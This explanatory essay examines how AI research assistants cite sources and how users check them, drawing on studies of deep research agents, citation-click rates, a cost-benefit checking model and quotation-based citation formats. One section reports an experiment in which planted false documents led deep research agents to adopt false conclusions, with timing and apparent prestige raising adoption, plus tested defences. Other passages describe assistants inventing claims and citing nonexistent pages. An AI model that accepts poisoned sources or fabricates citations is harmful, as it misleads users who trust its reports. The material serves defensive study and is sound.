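# How AI research assistants should make their claims easy for users to verify

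## What makes a claim easy to verify

An AI research assistant takes a question, searches for material, reads it and answers in prose. Some are chatbots that look up a few web pages before replying. Others, called deep research agents, run many searches by themselves and write long reports with citations. Both rely on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Language models sometimes produce statements that are false or that no document supports.

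Citations exist so that users can catch errors. A claim is any statement in the answer that could be true or false and that someone might want to check. A user who doubts a claim can open the cited source and look. For this to work, the source has to support the claim, and the user has to notice when it doesn't. These are separate problems. A company can improve its product's citations without users opening them more often, and users who check carefully gain little if the links lead to the wrong pages.

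### From question to cited answer

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes deep research as a loop of planning, searching and summarising, which the agent repeats until it writes the final report. Larger systems split the loop among several models or several copies of one model. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source deep research systems and finds the same roles in each. A searcher condenses the pages that the search engine returns, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone, because each role works mostly from what the previous role wrote.

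An assistant can make a mistake before it opens a page by dropping a condition from the question, as when a user asks for full-time jobs and the assistant plans a search for jobs of any kind. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) lists overly broad queries and stopping before the evidence is complete among the common faults. The resulting answer may fail to address what the user asked even if every citation in it is sound.

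Agents can also make mistakes with the documents they find, such as retrieving the right one and then ignoring it. The agents that Zhan and colleagues examined relied disproportionately on what they found early and tended to neglect more of the later material even as it became more relevant, though the 100 test questions were chosen to provoke errors. Summarizing can also introduce errors, especially when it combines several documents. In Nvidia's AI-Q, one of the three systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, 3.8% of the snippets taken from single documents had a fault, compared with 62% of the sentences sampled from summaries that merged everything a query returned.

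The next stage is writing the text and attaching citations. A sentence can have no basis in the material that the writer received, or it can rest on a note that had no citation. It can also lose its own citation, or keep one source and drop another that it needed. Hirsch and colleagues traced the faulty sentences in AI-Q's final reports to their origin and found that 84.7% of the faults arose with the orchestrator. About 70% of the orchestrator's faults concerned citations rather than invented content. These figures are approximate because a language model did the tracing, and its verdicts matched human ones on 76% of the 50 sentences that people also examined.

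Later steps can also repeat errors made in earlier ones. In one chain that Hirsch and colleagues reconstructed, the searcher made up a claim, and the researcher and orchestrator passed it on unchanged. The user sees only the finished sentence and its link.

A claim in an assistant's answer has one of three origins. A *read claim* comes from a document the assistant opened during the task. A *recalled claim* comes from the model's training. An *inferred claim* is one the assistant derived by calculating, comparing or generalising, and no single source states it. All three look alike on the screen, and any of them can carry a citation, even one the assistant found after producing the claim.

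### Support and truth

A source supports a claim if a reader of the source would agree that, according to it, the claim holds. This definition follows *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which calls its standard "attributable to identified sources". To meet the standard, a system must supply a statement *s* along with specific parts *P* of a body of documents, and an ordinary reader must affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

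A statement must be complete to pass the test. "He was 25 years old" fails until the reader fills in from the conversation that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source doesn't have to contain the statement word for word. A passage with Harrison's birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) is enough, because any reader can do the subtraction. But Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to reject a statement if its wording was misleading, it left out important context, or it changed even a slight detail.

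They deliberately did not test whether the source is right, so a false claim can pass if its source supports it, and a true claim can fail if its source does not. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, applied the same test to search engines that write cited answers. They took the word "verifiability" from Wikipedia, where it means that the sources provided must fully support each statement.

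The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain deliberately created a false claim that matched its source. He published a blog post about a South Dakota hot-dog-eating championship that never took place and ranked himself first. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, reports that a day later Google's AI-written summary listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and mentioned his victory. It is accurate to say that Germain won according to his post, and a user who opened the post would find that it supported the summary.

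*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on investment research, describes the reverse case, a true claim with a citation to a page that does not exist. A report put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion, which other sources confirm. The researchers searched for the cited page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and found no sign that it had ever existed. A user who checks the citation will probably discard the true claim or spend time finding evidence that the assistant should have supplied.

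Someone grading an assistant has to judge whether a citation supports a claim separately from whether the claim is true. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for deep research reports, has a judge model (a language model that decides whether a source supports a claim) give a verdict on each. The judge uses only the sources the report cited to assess the citation, but any available evidence to assess the fact. Under its instructions, the extra evidence cannot make up for a bad citation, and a page that would not load counts as missing evidence, not as evidence against the claim.

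### What checking costs

A claim is easy to verify when a user can decide whether it holds with little time and effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) applies a cost-benefit framework from behavioural economics, in which people weigh the benefit of engaging with a task against the effort involved, then check the AI's output, do the task alone, or accept the output unchecked. If using the AI's explanation takes as much effort as doing the task alone, the framework predicts that the explanation will not reduce overreliance, which is the acceptance of wrong AI answers. Similarly, users seem to have little reason to follow a citation if doing so takes as long as researching the question afresh.

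Verifying a claim involves four kinds of work, and the first two are finding the source and finding the relevant passage in it. Finding the source can be hard in a long report. *DEER* (2025), another benchmark for such reports, includes a special procedure for claims whose supporting citation appears in an earlier sentence or section. Paywalls and dead links add to the work. The user then has to find the sentences, table or figure that bear on the claim. It can also be unclear which claims a citation supports, since a marker after two statements may cover both or only the last, as Liu and colleagues point out.

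Once users can see the passage, they still have to understand it and decide whether it is enough to support the claim. In one example from Rashkin and colleagues, the passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to accept the claim, users also have to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions.

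Judgements like this are slow even for practised readers. Hirsch and colleagues paid graduate students to compare single sentences with the material behind them, and each sentence took about ten minutes. The students' first verdicts agreed well but far from perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). They also had to name the type of fault, which an ordinary user wouldn't need to do, but at that pace a report with 60 such sentences would take ten hours to check.

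A claim can be very well supported but slow to check. Suppose an assistant writes that a housing programme cut evictions by 12%, and links to a 200-page evaluation that gives the figure on page 143. The evaluation supports the claim, but the user must either read for several hours or try a keyword search, which fails if the number is in a chart or if the assistant rounded it from 11.8%. Giving the page number and the relevant sentence would cut the check to a minute or two.

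Checking a claim still takes work when another AI system does it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that checking prose is laborious for machines as well as people. One of its examples is a test in which systems look for research abstracts that support or refute a scientific claim. The task became substantially harder when the evidence had to come from an open collection, and when it only partly matched the claim's scope.

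### Epistemic legibility

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who checks the claims in non-fiction books for her blog Aceso Under Glass, named the quality she was looking for *epistemic legibility* (2022). A legible work makes it easy to see which claims its conclusions depend on and how to check them. Legibility is separate from correctness. A precise figure for England's GDP in 1700, given with the tax records and method used, is legible even if someone made the number up, but "Historically, England was rich" is not. When a legible claim is wrong, a reader can find out why and often explain the error briefly.

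Van Nostrand uses an example from the Covid-19 pandemic to show the harm that hard-to-verify claims can do. Health authorities maintained that the virus was not airborne because its particles were larger than 5 microns, but they gave no source for that threshold. By her account, a researcher eventually spent dozens to hundreds of hours establishing that the number probably came from studies of tuberculosis, a disease with unusually strict limits on particle size. People would have found the mistake much sooner if the authorities had cited a source.

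Van Nostrand also describes advertisements for alternative medicine that open with exact facts about the brain, backed by real citations, and then make a vague, uncited claim about what the pill does, which is the claim that matters. An AI report can unintentionally do the same, so the number of citations is a poor measure of how easy it is to check. She advises writers to give page numbers or timestamps, prefer sources that people can access, and spell out the steps from evidence to conclusion. She concedes that this takes time and makes prose drier, and she does not want it everywhere. The essay rests on one careful reader's experience rather than experiments, but its main distinction applies to AI answers with little change.

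### Why accuracy is not enough

The most obvious reason to want checkable claims is that assistants still make errors, at rates that vary considerably between systems and tasks. Another is that people remain responsible for the work they use assistants to produce. Zhan and colleagues used language models to polish their paper, but state that they take full responsibility for the final text. An analyst who forwards an AI report to a client is in much the same position, and needs a practical way to check whether the report is right to meet that responsibility.

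Claims that are easy to verify also help users oversee the assistant, which matters more as the systems improve. A user who knows less than the assistant cannot judge its conclusion directly, but can still check whether a cited passage exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether one step follows from the one before. These checks give the user a chance to notice if the assistant has a systematic error or is steering them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, includes a related requirement for actions. The assistant should summarise their important side effects and offer a fuller audit trail on request, so that the user keeps informed control. Checking citations will not, however, reveal evidence that the assistant left out.

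The cost-benefit framework implies that checking is a waste of time when errors are very rare and little depends on the answer. It is therefore partly right that a sufficiently accurate assistant needs no checking, just as people do not verify their pocket calculators.

But someone has to check that errors are rare. This is feasible for short questions with known answers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, notes that this kind of checking does not transfer to long reports with many claims, and that a report can score well on quality while individual citations remain unverifiable. Longer reports are also more likely to contain an error. If each of 100 claims has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%.

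More accurate answers are not always easier to check. At the request of The New York Times, the start-up Oumi tested Google's AI summaries on the same 4,326 searches in October 2025 and in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%, as the Miami Herald reports. These figures imply that answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% of the total to about 40%. Google disputes the study, saying that the benchmark contains errors and does not resemble real searches, and Oumi used its own AI to do the grading.

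Finally, some questions have no answer that can be scored as right or wrong. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks why one company wants to buy another. The recommended reply attributes the known reasons to reports, offers others as possibilities, and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. However good the assistant is, the user needs to see the reports, because how much to believe the reply depends on who reported what.

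## How people check AI answers in practice

Most people who read a cited AI answer do not open its sources. The clearest evidence concerns Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that often appear above its ordinary search results. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recorded the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. The participants clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*).

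That figure is approximate because the researchers did not see the pages the panel saw. They re-ran every search in April, noted up to three sources from each Overview, and counted a click if the next address a person visited matched one of them. They would have missed a click on a fourth source, or on one that Google had since replaced. But if a link appeared in both the Overview and the ordinary results, they credited the click to the Overview (Pew Research Center, *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 2025).

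People also clicked less on the ordinary results when there was an Overview (8% of visits, against 15% without one), and they more often ended their browsing session (26% against 16%). These differences remained when the researchers controlled for query length and form and for individual panellists' habits. The data are observational, so the researchers make no causal claim. Google may tend to show Overviews for questions that a short answer can settle. Even without an Overview, most searches did not lead to a click on a result, so the 1% figure partly reflects how people use search engines.

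A user study by Kevin Indig and Eric van Buskirk found higher click rates, with 19% of searchers on phones and 7.4% on desktop computers clicking on a citation, according to Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews*. The rates may be higher because they appear to count people rather than page visits, and someone who makes several searches has several chances to click. People may also check more carefully when they know that researchers are watching. The median participant scrolled through only 30% of the Overview, so many might never have seen a source listed near the end.

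### Checking inside a chatbot

Chatbot users seem to open sources somewhat more often, but the evidence is thin. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. The students had to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but the researchers said nothing about the references. The rates at which students hovered over or clicked on references were below 25% for every system and highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

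The students were satisfied anyway, with ratings mostly above 4 out of 5. They often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even when the system's references were poor. They checked surprisingly little for people who had been told to judge accuracy. But these were 12 students with nothing at stake, and they may have felt able to answer some of the questions themselves, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. The products also date from July 2025, and cursor movements do not show everything a person reads.

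Users can also question the assistant directly. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. A language model classified the user's next message after each answer. In about three quarters of the exchanges, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of those exchanges.

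This rate is much higher than the click rate, but it covers only answers that users replied to. It also counts messages like "Are you sure?", which ask the system that made the claim to check it. The records do not show whether anyone opened a source, and often there was none to open. About 32% of the answers that users could have checked appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address.

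### What unopened citations do

Citations affect users who never open them. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a question-answering website and paid 303 people to ask it ten questions each. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the site cut to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, others one or five. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when the user hovered over it. For some of the participants who saw citations, these led to Google results for the answer, while for the rest, the site picked them at random from pages it had found for other people's questions.

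Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, although relevant ones increased trust further. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (just under 10%), and more than half never did so. Even these figures overstate how much they checked, because hovering over a citation shows its web address, not the contents of the page.

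When people looked at random citations, the citations no longer raised their trust. They rated it 7.55 on average, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that is not statistically significant. People who checked an answer, whatever its citations, trusted it less. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that distrust leads people to check, but the experiment cannot rule out that checking made them distrustful. Participants also reported their trust through a single question and chose their own topics, so some of them probably knew the answer already.

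Interviews suggest why people can find a link persuasive without opening it. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* draws on interviews with people in the United States and India about how they find information. Most considered it proof of accuracy that a chatbot showed its sources, and few opened the sources every time. Columbia Journalism Review reports that participants in a study by GAIN, a Northwestern University project on AI and news, scanned citations for outlets such as The New York Times or CNN. This is a sensible way to judge whether a source is reputable, but it doesn't show whether the source supports the claim, because an assistant can cite an article from an excellent newspaper that contradicts what the assistant wrote.

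People who ignore citations may still check AI answers in other ways. Moran, Rosala and Brown (2025), of the user-research firm Nielsen Norman Group, observed nine people in North America and the UK working on their own research tasks. According to Search Engine Land, no participant relied on AI for everything, and even heavy users compared its answers with Google or visited other pages. Nine people are too few to estimate how common this is, but counting clicks on citations will miss the checking that users do through separate searches.

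### People who set out to check

Peer reviewers of research papers check few citations, even though they have expertise and a duty to be critical. For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers and then surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience in AI and human-computer interaction. The interviewees picked out the citations on which a paper's argument depended, such as those used to show a gap in earlier research. They tended to skip background citations if the surrounding text seemed reasonable. "I don't have time to review every reference paper", one said.

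In the survey, 87.7% of respondents said lack of time makes citations hard to verify, and 63.1% said it was difficult to find the exact statement in the source. Nearly half mentioned mental effort, and about 40% had trouble accessing the cited paper. When Fang and colleagues asked which tools they would like, respondents most often requested help finding the supporting passage. Fewer than 5% of the people invited completed the survey, and those who did may care more about citations than their colleagues do. The survey concerned papers by human authors, but the obstacles would be much the same in a long AI report.

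Experts can repeat an unchecked citation for decades. Fang and colleagues describe a short 1980 letter, which stated that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Other works have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of these citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients, though anyone could have learned this by reading the letter, which takes a minute or two.

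Researchers also admit to taking shortcuts with their own references. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey about references invented by AI systems, in which 41.5% of the 94 valid respondents said they copied reference entries into their papers without checking them. Among the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7% did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. The true figures may be worse, since people like to appear diligent. In the same survey, 86.7% said they verified references, which is hard to reconcile with the share who copied them unchecked.

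Checking references by hand is slow. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references in published papers as possibly non-existent, and a team of 16 people took about a month to check them manually. That is roughly eight references per person per working day, if they did nothing else. The team checked only whether each cited work existed, not whether it supported the claim it was cited for.

People with good tools often begin by asking an AI system. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to fact-check an article about the film industry and gave them the dataset behind it. Participants could run an automatic AI check, question a chatbot, browse the data in a table or draw charts. Nine participants, the largest group, favoured getting a verdict from the AI and then confirming it by hand. Six started by hand and used the AI as a supplement,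 and four did both at once. Many switched approach from one claim to the next.

Confirming by hand helped only slightly. The researchers had planted six claims in the article and decided on the right verdict for each. Across 79 verdicts on these claims, the automatic check was right 71% of the time and the participants 76%. Both did very well on accurate claims, but on misleading ones the automatic check was right 41% of the time and the participants 52%. Most of the mistakes concerned a single claim, that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling, which was based on the true statistic that dramas have the highest average rating. A chart confirms the statistic but doesn't help readers see that the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

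The participants nevertheless rated their confidence at 6.35 out of 7 on average. They were also unusually well prepared. Most came from technical fields and used AI almost daily, and they already had the relevant data, which ordinary users would have to find first. Even so, they averaged six verdicts in about 24 minutes, or four minutes per claim.

People also often check an answer with a second AI system. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. A browser extension logged the pages they visited. Participants who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, but those who used traditional web search did not. This is encouraging for quick factual questions, but two assistants can make the same mistake if they rely on the same pages. For example, a second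 assistant asked about the hot-dog-eating championship that Thomas Germain invented might have given the same answer from the same blog post.

### When a check is worth the effort

Much of this behaviour makes sense if checking has a price. For a single claim, the cost-benefit framework in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, suggests a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is wrong, *L* the loss the user would suffer by relying on it if it is wrong, and *C* the verification cost. The user checks when

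*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a user's time is worth £30 an hour, or 50p a minute. A four-minute check, the average in the FYI study, then costs £2. If the assistant shows the user the right passage and the check takes 30 seconds, it costs 25p. The table applies the rule to three invented claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong.

| Claim | Loss if wrong | Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | Check at £2? | Check at 25p? |
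|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year a film came out, for a chat with a friend | £1 | 5p | No | No |
| A museum's opening hours, before a day trip | £20 | £1 | No | Yes |
| The deadline for a tax appeal | £500 | £25 | Yes | Yes |

Making the check eight times faster changes the user's decision only for the museum. The film still isn't worth checking, even if it takes only half a minute, and the tax deadline was already worth checking. At this error rate, the faster check changes behaviour only when the possible loss is between £5 and £40.

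The benefit of quicker checks for a whole report therefore depends on how many of its claims have an expected loss between 25p and £2. In a report with 60 claims, for example, 45 might have an expected loss below 25p, 12 between 25p and £2, and three above £2. If each check takes four minutes, or £2 of the user's time, the user checks three claims in 12 minutes. If each takes 30 seconds, or 25p, the user checks 15 claims in seven and a half minutes. That is a large improvement, and the three claims the user would have checked anyway also take less time, but 45 of the 60 claims still go unchecked.

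Real users don't know *p*, so they have to apply the rule using a guess, and citations can change that guess. If a link to a familiar newspaper lowers a user's estimate of the chance that the museum's hours are wrong from 5% to 1%, the expected loss falls from £1 to 20p, and even the 30-second check no longer seems worthwhile. A citation can therefore make a claim easier to check but less likely to be checked. Errors reduce users' trust. One participant in the FYI study stopped using the automatic check for the rest of the session after it got a single claim wrong.

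People also miss errors when they check. If a user catches only about half of the errors, as the FYI participants did with misleading claims, checking is about half as useful as it would be if they caught them all. A user who has learned this from experience might reasonably check less.

An error can also harm someone other than the person best placed to catch it, who then has less reason to check than the stakes warrant. In the GhostCite survey, 91.5% of respondents held authors primarily responsible for the accuracy of citations, and only 3.2% named reviewers. A reviewer who misses a bad citation suffers little for it, while later readers may be seriously harmed. The same is true of an employee who passes on an AI report that other people will act on.

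Invented references are also rare enough that looking up every reference by hand seems a poor use of a reviewer's time. Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 of them among 2.2 million citations in published papers, or about one in 3,000. Their method probably missed some, and it did not check whether real papers supported the claims they were cited for. Software can look up references with almost no effort per reference, and 70.2% of the respondents strongly supported building it into submission systems.

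Later research supports the rule only in part. The reviewers in Fang and colleagues' survey put more effort into citations about methods than into background citations, as one would expect if they were weighing the stakes. But Yazan and colleagues found that users' decisions to verify depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and less on the answer's properties. Some participants checked regardless of context, and others trusted the chatbot by default. Similarly, Biswas and Lin found that checking and challenging were concentrated in particular conversations.

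The rule could still hold if trusting users assume a very low *p* for every claim and suspicious users assume a high one. This is plausible, but it makes the rule almost impossible to refute. Many people probably also follow habits instead of weighing each claim. The experiment was not a strong test of stakes, because participants earned only £0.10 per question answered, so a mistake cost them very little.

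Without some help from the assistant, users also seem to struggle to tell which answers need checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested ways of displaying an AI system's uncertainty. In the baseline condition, people checked right and wrong answers at rates that did not differ significantly, but one type of uncertainty marking made people click links more often on wrong answers.

### What designers should assume

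Designers should expect users to check only a few claims in a long report, and perhaps none in a short answer. Making claims easy to check is most useful for those that could change what the user does, such as the price in a purchasing decision or the dosage in a medical answer. Even if every claim is equally easy to check, users have to guess which ones matter unless the assistant tells them.

Designers should also expect that most checks won't involve opening the source. The user may glance at the name of a website, ask the assistant whether it is sure, or try another chatbot. Users will often look only at the evidence shown in the answer itself. This makes low click rates hard to interpret, since they could mean that users are satisfied, that little depends on the answer, or that checking is too much trouble.

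Users will treat the presence of a citation as evidence for a claim. A company that adds links without checking that they support the claims may gain trust it hasn't earned, and few users will find out. The assistant therefore has to check each citation before the user sees it.

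## Choosing a source and pointing to the passage

Users open few sources, so the assistant should do as much of the checking as it can in advance and leave them a check that takes seconds. It has to choose a reliable source, find the lines that bear on the claim, and point the user directly to them.

### The procedure

Take the earlier example of a housing programme that cut evictions by 12%, and suppose the assistant first met the figure in a newspaper article. It should then:

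1. Find the most original source available. The article mentions an evaluation of the programme, so the assistant looks for that.
2. Open the evaluation and read it. Search-result snippets leave things out, and the model's memory of a document may be wrong.
3. Locate the passage with the figure, and read the surrounding text for anything that qualifies it.
4. Attach the passage to the single claim it supports. If the answer's next sentence gives the programme's cost, that sentence needs its own citation.
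5. Record the author, date and address, with the page number or exact position, so that the link opens at the right lines.

The assistant may have to change the claim to match the passage. Suppose page 143 reads, "Eviction filings fell by 11.8% among participating households in the first year." A filing is a court case that a landlord starts, and many don't end in eviction. The assistant should write that filings fell, because the evaluation doesn't support a claim about evictions.

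OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers who build on its models, offers two sets of instructions to copy, which differ on where to put citations. One puts them at the end of the paragraph unless the paragraph is long, and the other at the end of the sentence they support. The second is better for checking because it leaves less doubt about which claim each citation covers.

### Four grades of citation

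The table shows the housing claim with four citations, from the least to the most precise.

| Grade | What the user gets | What the user must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The housing department's name and a link to its home page | Find the evaluation, find the passage, read it and judge whether it supports the claim |
| Page | A link to the 200-page evaluation | Find the passage, read it and judge |
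| Passage | A link that opens the evaluation at page 143, with the paragraph number | Click, read the paragraph and judge |
| Exact quotation | The sentence about filings beside the claim, plus the link to page 143 | Read one sentence and judge, and click if the context matters |

The quotation lets a user see without clicking that the figure concerns filings, participating households and a single year. Users still have to decide whether to believe the evaluation. They also have to trust that the quotation is genuine, but software can check it against the source text.

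Developers also choose how large a unit of text the model can cite. OpenAI describes three options: a whole document, a block such as a paragraph, and a range of lines. It recommends blocks for most systems, because whole documents are imprecise and line ranges are harder for models to cite. Software can then highlight a sentence within the block.

### Original sources and credible ones

Each retelling of a fact can drop a condition, as happened when later papers cited the 1980 letter about addiction without saying that it covered only hospital patients. Raymond Arnold (2026) addresses this with instructions for Claude in *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Under these instructions, Claude should prefer a person's own writing to a journalist's summary, a court filing or research paper to news coverage of it, and the earliest credible version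 of a quotation to later ones. If it can find only a secondhand version, it has to say so.

An original source can still be false. Thomas Germain's blog post is the original source for his hot-dog-eating title, and a company's press release is often the original source for its own sales figures. These documents are the best evidence of what someone said, but an independent source may be better evidence of what happened. For some questions, a secondary source is better anyway. A careful review of 30 drug trials, for example, usually gives stronger evidence about whether the drug works than any one of the trials.

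Search also creates a problem, because a page that repeats a false claim closely matches a query about that claim. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads assistants to cite unreliable sites. They collected 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They put each claim to four assistants in six wordings, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from one who believed it. They rated the cited sites mainly using Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers about 8,000 sites, and excluded unrated sites from the percentages.

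| Assistant | Citations to credible sites | Citations to non-credible sites | Average sources per conversation | Conversations with a disinformation source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |

Although disinformation sites made up about 2% of GPT-5's citations, they appeared in about one in seven of its conversations because it cited so many sources. The four assistants together cited around 130 disinformation sources on the war in Ukraine, more than on any other topic, and roughly three quarters of those were tied to Russian propaganda outlets. When Qwen Chat cited at least one unreliable site, about 60% of the statements in its answer rested on unreliable evidence.

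The user's wording made a small difference. Of GPT-4o's citations, 1.8% were non-credible for the sceptical user and 2.7% for the believer. In the 58 of 600 conversations where GPT-5 switched to a slower "thinking" mode, 85.8% of its citations went to credible sites, compared with 69.8% in the other conversations. But GPT-5 selected the mode itself, so the questions in those 58 conversations may have been easier to source.

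These products date from the second half of 2025. The test covered topics that attract misinformation, which makes them harder than most. But it was also easier than ordinary use because every claim had already been debunked, and most questions people ask have no fact-check to find. Both OpenAI models cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations.

One bad source can change the conclusion of a long report. Zhu, Li and colleagues generated documents supporting a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks, then placed them among the material available to two open-source deep research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three different models (*Is Deep Research Reliable?*, July 2026). No report adopted the false conclusion without these documents, but 54.7% did with one document. Adding more made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three.

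The agents' reports adopted a false document's conclusion 61.0% of the time when it looked like a research paper from a prestigious institution, compared with 46.2% for papers from obscure institutions and 37.5% for social media posts from prestigious ones. Prestige made a bigger difference for Google's Gemini Deep Research, with rates of 54% for high-authority institutions and 8% for low-authority ones. An assistant that judges sources by whether they look credible will therefore tend to accept a good forgery. Checking that the institution exists and lists the paper would be a better test.

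Timing mattered more than either. The adoption rate was 40.5% when the agents saw the false documents before starting their research and 85.5% when they saw them just before writing. The documents' rank in the search results had almost no effect.

Zhu and colleagues also tested two defences on DeerFlow, where adoption without any defence ranged from 60% to 76% depending on the model. The first was an instruction to treat everything as unverified until corroborated, and to support crucial claims with primary sources or independent evidence. It reduced adoption to between 37% and 57%. The second was another agent that checked the finished report claim by claim, which reduced adoption to between 20% and 58%. With both defences, adoption ranged from 15% to 62%, and one model did worse than with either defence alone.

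Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five search-enabled models had all recognised as misleading when asked to check them. Models can apparently spot such documents when that is their whole task, but often don't while writing a report. This is a reason to check each source separately when the agent opens it, before its contents enter the notes. The experiment doesn't show how often agents encounter such documents on the real web. Gemini also received them as supplied files, which it may have had more reason to trust than search results.

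One well-chosen source is not enough for claims that the conclusion depends on. In his instructions, Arnold asks for the single best source unless the user wants a comparison, which keeps answers short. For high-stakes work, he suggests adding a stronger model to look for evidence that supports or contradicts a claim. This seems the safer default for any claim the user will act on.

### Quotation and paraphrase

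Quoting a source exactly prevents errors that come from rewording it. Arnold proposes that the assistant answer factual questions by finding a primary source, quoting it exactly and naming the quotation's author. The user could expand the quotation into the full document, with the quoted words highlighted. A cheap, fast model would check that the quotation is accurate. Tables would count as quotations, and the assistant could shorten a source but not add to it. Arnold wants every claim to name a person who is responsible for it, if necessary in the form "By Alice Foo, according to Bob Bar".

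His instructions, called "Direct Quotes", set out a fixed format:

- a summary of under 100 characters
- a quotation, usually of two to six sentences, with the most important ones in bold
- the date and name of the source, with a link to the passage where possible.

The assistant should prefer quoting a continuous passage to joining fragments, and it should mark any omission. If it finds no reliable source, it has to say so instead of guessing the wording. Arnold uses these instructions himself but reports no test of them, so they are supported mostly by argument.

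One commenter objected that this works only when someone has already stated the fact explicitly, at a level the user can follow, so the assistant can't explain, combine sources or reason about something new. Arnold agreed that people mostly want those things. For them, he said, the assistant should retrieve the quotations first, write its synthesis, and then check it against the originals, which users should be able to see with at most one extra step and preferably none. This is sensible, but it gives up much of the original guarantee, because someone has to judge whether a synthesis follows from its sources, while software can confirm that a quotation is accurate.

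Another commenter thought that AI companies discourage long quotations to avoid copyright lawsuits, and that quote-first answers would therefore remain a third-party add-on. A third reported that the model's instructions on Claude's chat website limit it to one quotation per source, of under 15 words, though Claude Code, a coding tool from the same company, did not have this rule. Arnold said this explained why he had needed so many attempts to get his instructions working, but he didn't offer a way around the limit. A short quotation with a link to the full passage would partly solve the problem. For example, the sentence about eviction filings would fit within the limit because it has 12 words.

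An accurate quotation can also mislead without its context, and short quotations make this more likely. Suppose the evaluation's next sentence says that filings also fell by 11.2% among similar households outside the programme. The quotation is still exact and would pass a software check, but the programme now appears to have had almost no effect. A user who sees only the quoted sentence will probably be more confident in the wrong conclusion than one who sees no quotation.

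OpenAI's guide suggests telling the model not to interpret sources selectively. This instruction does no harm, but it depends on the model detecting what it has left out. It seems more reliable to have a second model read several paragraphs on either side of the quotation and check for anything that would change the quotation's meaning. If it finds something, the answer should quote that too, even if this makes the quotation longer.

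Paraphrase can still put a technical sentence into plain words, make clear who "he" refers to, and fit the source into an argument. A commenter on Arnold's post complained that models' summaries turn "vague and slippery" and asked for excerpts instead. An assistant can provide both, with the paraphrase in the running text and the quotation beside it, so that the user can compare them.

### Attaching the citation

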